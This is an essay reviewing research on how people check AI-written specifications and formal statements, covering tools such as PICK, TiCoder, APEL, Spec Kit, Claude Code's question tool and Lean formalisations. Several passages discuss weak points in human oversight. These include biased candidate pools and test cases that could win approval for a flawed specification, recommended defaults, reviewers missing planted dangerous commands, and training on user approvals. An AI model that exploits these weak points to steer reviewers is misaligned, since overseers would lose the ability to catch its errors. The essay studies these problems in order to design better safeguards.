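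The gap between 84% and 64% isn't significant, but one test suggests a possible reason for it. The function had to find the smallest number, counting from zero, that was missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, approved it. Half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. A proposed answer seems to work like a default. It helped here because it was correct, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not catch a wrong one. On another problem, though, everyone who saw wrong proposed answers rejected them. Both results are tentative because only about five people saw each version.

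TiCoder tolerates user mistakes less well than PICK, because one wrong answer removes every correct program. When Fakhoury and colleagues simulated a user who never makes mistakes, a single question raised GPT-4's success rate on one set of problems from 67% to 82%. They treat such figures as an upper bound.

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to database queries. One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query looked for first names that appear among both cat owners and dog owners. The system, APEL, can expose the fault with a tiny database in which Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat. The faulty query returns "Alice", but a person can see, without reading the query, that the correct answer leaves Alice out.

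Eleven people who couldn't program worked through 240 such requests. Their choices led to the correct query 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the language model's first choice. Database experts who had labelled the same requests earlier also scored 75%.

APEL uses probabilities instead of a count of votes. Each candidate starts with a weight that reflects how often the language model wrote it, and each answer from a person multiplies the weights according to how reliable such answers are. This can favour whatever the model writes most, whereas PICK starts all distinct candidates equally. If 90% of the model's output is variants of the robot's candidate B and 10% is candidate A, and people answer correctly nine times in ten, one answer in favour of A makes the two equally likely, and a second raises A to 90%.

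### What choice architecture remains

PICK hides the list of candidates, which removes much of what can steer a reviewer in an ordinary menu. The reviewer sees no first position or recommended option. A decoy has little chance to influence the choice, because each candidate gains or loses votes by its own behaviour, not by comparison with other candidates. PICK also offers a stronger protection. If the pool contains exactly the specification the reviewer wants, and the reviewer judges every case correctly, that specification never gets a downvote, whatever cases the software picks.

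When the right candidate is missing, the choice of cases can determine which candidate remains. Suppose a manager would accept any stop within 1 second, but the pool contains only A, which allows up to 0.5 seconds, and B, which allows up to 2. The two differ on stops that take between 0.5 and 2 seconds. If the software shows stops of 0.6 and 0.7 seconds, the manager correctly accepts both, which eliminates A. If it shows stops of 1.8 and 1.9 seconds, the manager correctly rejects both, which eliminates B.

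Drawing the cases at random still favors A, because two thirds of the range between A and B lies above the manager's limit. If the software shows two random cases from that range in each round, it will end with A 64% of the time, B 16% of the time, and neither 20% of the time. Only the last result is accurate. Adding candidate D, with its limit of 1 second, would solve the problem, so the pool of candidates again matters more than the cases.

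Distinguishing examples also leave out some of what matters when choosing between A and B. B allows everything that A allows, plus the slower stops. Every case that separates them is therefore a slow stop with a person in the zone, and many people will reject those on sight. The 40 false stops a day that A causes never appear among the examples, because a robot that halts in an empty aisle satisfies both formulas. The method is good for finding out what somebody meant but much less suited to a trade-off between safety and cost, where the reviewer also needs the predicted consequences of each candidate.

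The language model that generates the candidates can also influence the result in other ways. PICK lets users read the descriptions and confidence scores that the model supplies with its candidates. PICK also asks the model to suggest cases, which is sensible because some cases are more informative than others. For example, the date 22-04-2012 shows which number is the day, but 10-10-2012 doesn't. However, this means the model influences both the candidates and the cases used to test them.

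PICK's designers also relied on knowledge of people. They show cases in pairs because psychologists have found that contrasts help people notice features they would otherwise overlook. They suggest generating candidates from catalogues of known human errors, such as the missing "always" in temporal logic, so that the cases will expose those errors. The designers applied this human model in advance to improve accuracy, whichever candidate wins, and the running tool doesn't need to predict what a particular reviewer will approve. The same catalogue would be just as useful to someone who wanted a flawed formula approved, since it lists the flaws that people tend to miss.

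None of these studies used a generator that favoured one outcome. Researchers wrote the wrong candidates themselves, took them from language models or collected them from earlier participants, and none of the errors was intended to deceive. The results therefore show that distinguishing examples help people catch mistakes, but not how well people would do if a system chose its candidates and cases to win approval for a particular specification.

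### Safeguards for building a menu

**Independent generators** can reduce gaps and slants in the pool. If four models each omit the leap-year rule 30% of the time and err independently, all four will omit it less than 1% of the time. Real models learn from much the same text and probably share many misconceptions, so the benefit will be smaller. As with the rival candidates in formal models, a second generator helps only if it errs in a different direction. None of these studies compared a mixed pool with one from a single model.

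Independent tests can expose a flaw that all the candidates share, because such tests don't depend on differences between candidates. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, had AI agents write small tests for a library of 52 verified algorithms, and the tests revealed notable gaps in the specifications of eight. One specification allowed a hash table, a structure for storing data, to refuse every new entry even when it had space. Swamy and Lahiri suggest having separate agents write the tests and the specifications, and hiding the tests from the agents that write the proofs. They haven't reported a trial of that separation.

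Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, don't use a language model to generate candidates, so no model can bias the pool. Their program lists every temporal formula up to a certain size, sometimes more than five million, and removes those that conflict with the user's answers. When it compared every rival formula, it identified all 36 targets, with an average of about six questions beyond an initial ten. But the method works only for short formulas, and the "user" in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake. If a person answered one question wrong, the program would permanently remove the right formula.

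Experiments in this field often simulate the user. In the last step of the method in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), a programmer judges one case that separates two candidates, but the experiments replaced the programmer with a program that had access to the right answer. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses a language model as the judge by design. If all the candidates agree, no case distinguishes them and the judge's checks count as passed, even though the candidates may all be wrong.

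**Random order** addresses the advantage of being listed first, which the ballot and working-paper studies give good reason to expect. Fakhoury and colleagues shuffled their programs and Zhong and colleagues shuffled their query results, but neither team compared this with a fixed order, so their studies don't show how much the shuffling helped. Shuffling also evens out the advantage only on average. It stops a system from listing its top-ranked candidate first every time, but the one reviewer who approves a given specification still sees some candidate at the top.

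**An explicit "none of these" option** lets people avoid picking the least bad candidate. The evidence for offering it alone is weak. Only 26% of the control group chose it on the dates problem, where it was the right answer, and seven people chose it on the a/b problem, where it was wrong. People seem to need a reason to reject a whole list, and concrete cases can provide one, so a menu should include both the option and concrete cases.

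**Cases written by the user** address a biased selection of cases and can reveal a flaw that every candidate shares. PICK lets users enter their own cases and edit the ones it shows. A warehouse manager might enter a run in which the robot halts, waits half a second and drives on. Software that picks cases to distinguish the candidates would not propose this run if they all treated it alike. There is little direct evidence on user-written cases, and it is not very encouraging. Programmers in the TiCoder study made more mistakes when they had to supply outputs, and people in the capture-the-flag follow-up gained little from drawing their own routes. It is probably worth letting someone who knows the warehouse add cases, but a tool shouldn't depend on them.

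**A record of unseen candidates** addresses the selection rule. No experiment has tested whether such records change what people approve. PICK can already apply old answers to new candidates, and an auditor's program could make the record more useful in a similar way. It could apply the reviewer's answers to the whole pool and list every unseen candidate that fits them as well as the approved one does. The list could be long, because four yes-or-no answers can sort candidates into at most 16 groups, so a pool of 200 distinct candidates would average at least 12 per group. The program could then find a new case on which the candidates in the approved candidate's group differ, and ask the reviewer about it.

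## What tools already in use show

While PICK and TiCoder are research tools, many programmers now see AI-written options in everyday coding assistants, which draft a specification or plan, ask about unclear points and then write the code. These specifications are mostly in ordinary language, and no proof depends on them. But developers of formal specification tools could easily copy how these assistants present options.

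### How coding assistants ask

*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) compares three tools for "spec-driven development", which roughly means writing a specification before writing code with AI. One of them, Amazon's Kiro, drafts a list of requirements, then a design, then a list of tasks. The user approves each document or asks for changes before Kiro moves on. Kiro's users see only one proposal at a time, like the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's referendums, but unlike those voters, they can amend it.

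GitHub's Spec Kit, another of the three, has an optional step called "clarify". Its prompt is public, for example as *speckit-clarify* in Tessl's registry. A language model following this prompt scans the draft specification for gaps in ten categories, such as security, edge cases and vague adjectives. It ranks the possible questions by impact and uncertainty and asks at most five, one at a time. For multiple-choice questions, the model is instructed to "present your recommended option prominently at the top with clear reasoning", above a table of two to five options.

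For the warehouse robot, the model might generate a question about how soon the robot must stop, list 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds as options, and recommend 1 second. If the manager types "yes", the model immediately writes that limit into the specification. It also adds a line to a log, but the prescribed format includes only the question and the final answer. An auditor reading the log couldn't tell which limits the manager had rejected, or whether the model had recommended 1 second.

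Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude supplies questions with options, and the application returns the label of the option the user selects. OpenSkillIndex's *cc-askuserquestion*, a third-party guide, adds limits on the number of questions and options and advises putting the recommended option first. The coding agent opencode has a similar rule. According to a copy of its prompt on GitCode, if the model recommends an option, it must "make that the first option in the list" and add "(Recommended)" after the label.

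| Tool | Options shown | Order and recommendation | If the user just accepts | Own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | One draft at a time | No alternatives to order | Kiro moves to the next document | Yes, by asking for changes |
| Spec Kit's clarify step | 2 to 5 per question | The model states its recommendation above the table | "Yes" puts the recommendation into the specification | Up to five words, where the model thinks it appropriate |
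| Claude Code's question tool | 2 to 4 per question | The model puts its recommendation first and labels it | Claude receives the chosen label | Always, under "Other" |
| opencode's question tool | Set by the model | The model puts any recommendation first and labels it | The model receives the chosen label | Yes, unless switched off |

Other published prompts are similar. *Ask questions if underspecified*, from the security company Trail of Bits, tells the model to bold its recommended choices, and users can accept them all by replying "defaults". LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION* guarantees an "Other" option on every multiple-choice question. One add-on in GitHub's *Community Presets* moves Spec Kit's questions into Claude Code's menu, "with a recommended option and reasoning on every question". GitHub lists such add-ons without reviewing their code.

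Spec Kit displays the recommended option prominently, labels it, argues for it and lets the user accept it with the shortest possible reply. The experiments on defaults suggest that the label alone could change many choices. The recommendation may well be good, and a programmer with many small decisions to make will welcome it. But time pressure tends to strengthen the effect of defaults, and OpenSkillIndex lists a 60-second limit on replies in Claude Code's tool.

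The option to write another answer is a protection, but Spec Kit's five-word limit weakens it. A manager who wants the robot to stop within 1 second and stay still until the person leaves can't say so in five words. They would have to notice that the recommended answer left something out and edit the specification afterwards.

Spec Kit's prompt tells the model to choose its recommendation by best practice, common patterns, lower risk and the project's stated goals. The criteria don't include what the user is likely to accept. The steering comes from a fixed layout that the designers chose and anyone can read, so it does not amount to optimising over the reviewer. However, the model may still take into account what it has inferred about the user when it applies the criteria.

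One programmer's experience shows both that such questions are useful and that people may answer them with little thought. In *Day 21 開工*, mikewang (2026) gave Spec Kit an existing specification for an event registration system and told it not to fill any gaps itself. Spec Kit marked 21 points as unclear, and the programmer answered them all in a single file, following the most common practice in the market. The clarify step then found a contradiction between two of the answers and two conflicts with the original text. The tool was evidently good at finding gaps, but the answers came mostly from convention, which is also one of the criteria behind Spec Kit's own recommendations.

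### What acceptance rates can show

The best public figures on acceptance come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether Claude may take a particular action, such as running a command. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

A specification is more like a plan than a permission prompt, because it is longer, comes up less often and concerns what the user wants. So the 39% is some reassurance that people don't approve everything. It doesn't show that the plans they reject are the flawed ones, since a user might send back a sound plan over a detail and approve a flawed one that reads well. A clarify question that takes a one-word "yes", however, is closer to a permission prompt.

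Anthropic also tested whether people notice a bad request. Partway through each session of a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Dezfouli and colleagues had exploited the same weakness in their go/no-go experiment by placing rare shapes late in the task.

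The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own code, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. Still, the test measured how often people catch dangerous commands, which the 97% approval rate doesn't. If ordinary users also catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, an overall rejection rate of 3% is compatible with any share of dangerous commands from zero to about 22% (0.03/0.136). Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which is plausible, but not because of the approval rate.

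The 97% figure also excludes actions that triggered no prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. So the count may be missing the people who approve most readily.

No toolmaker appears to have published how often users take the recommended option when a tool offers several. Such a figure would also be hard to interpret. Suppose users choose the recommended option 80% of the time on menus of four. They might ignore the label, with 80% preferring that option. Or they might have no preference, with 73% taking whichever option is labeled as recommended and the rest spread evenly over all four (0.73 + 0.27/4 ≈ 0.80). The tool's records would look the same in both cases.

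A small experiment could distinguish the two cases. For a random half of its users, the tool would remove the recommendation label and shuffle the options. Users would still choose the model's top option 80% of the time in the first case, but only 25% of the time in the second. Nobody would receive a false recommendation, and at worst some users would have to read a little more. These tools usually put the labelled option first, so the makers would have to vary the label and the position separately to learn which one matters.

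Testing whether people would notice a flawed option requires planting flaws, as in Anthropic's test, because randomizing the order can't show this. A specification tool could occasionally show a candidate with a missing "always", record whether the reviewer approves it, and withdraw it before it takes effect. Anthropic likewise prevented harm by changing only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

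### Whether makers train on acceptances

Cursor openly trains its models on users' reactions, which can shift a selection rule from merit towards approval. It's less clear whether the models behind tools that present plans and questions are trained this way. One Anthropic analysis used only sessions from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for "training and analysis", but it doesn't state whether Claude learns from which plans users approve or which options they pick. The question tool returns a record that pairs each question with the label the user chose. This data would be convenient for training, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic uses it that way.

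Spec Kit is a set of prompts that run inside a separate coding agent, so whether its users' approvals become training data depends on whoever trains that agent's model. Outsiders can read the published criteria for a recommendation but not the training history of the model that applies them. It is also unclear whether Amazon trains on the approvals that Kiro collects.

### Formal statements in mathematics

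Mathematicians who use proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, now face the problem of reviewing AI-written formal text on a much larger scale. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took people about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

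Lean checks the proof, but somebody has to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem the paper announces. This is the first of four questions Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends asking about AI-generated code. The other three, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them, are whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms and whether a second checker agrees. Computers can do most of the checking for these three.

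Xena illustrates the first question with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because the natural numbers ℕ in Lean include 0, and setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean would catch this mistake indirectly, because a false statement has no valid proof. It gives no such protection against a statement that is true but weaker than the one intended, such as the specification that an empty list satisfies.

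Even reading the statement can be a large task. The blog describes an AI-written formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. The blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against a definition that leaves a group out, since the theorem would then be false, but weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, which could make the theorem easier to prove.

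In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. Lean code came with 290 of the theorems, and Xena counts around 38 of these (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that some of the formalisations were unfinished. Xena has no reason to think that the remaining files would fail the four tests, but nobody had yet applied the tests systematically.

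These cases look more like framing than error. "Comes with Lean code" accurately describes the Lech paper, but a hurried reader may think it means Lean has checked the main result. A specification tool could mislead in the same way by marking a candidate "verified" when the proof covers only one of its clauses.

A mismatch can also lie deeper in the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow with the Lean code released alongside it. OpenAI's paper proves that solutions can blow up in finite time. Its Lemma 8.6 bounds the derivatives of one function up to order m by those of another up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, which makes it a weaker result. They differ because the Lean proof takes a slightly different route.

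The main theorem is unaffected, since Lean checked a complete proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean hasn't confirmed the lemma as written, not that the lemma is wrong. To show how easily this can happen, they used a simpler case, giving ChatGPT a faulty proof about a polynomial and asking for it in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof that used the right roots. The code compiled, but Lean hadn't checked the argument they supplied. A reviewer who approves an English explanation of a formula runs a similar risk, because the verifier will use the formula, not the explanation.

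Small projects have the problem too. After reading Xena's questions, the people who run the Artificial Wasteland website checked the 26 Lean files that support its pages. Several independent checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved. Those statements have since been corrected.

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes all the code. AI can also help with the comparison. After Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT they were concerned about Lemma 8.6, it located the extra derivative in both texts in under three and a half minutes. But they had pointed it to the right lemma, and it could compare the code with an exact inequality in the paper. A reviewer of specifications often has only an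 informal wish to compare with the formula.
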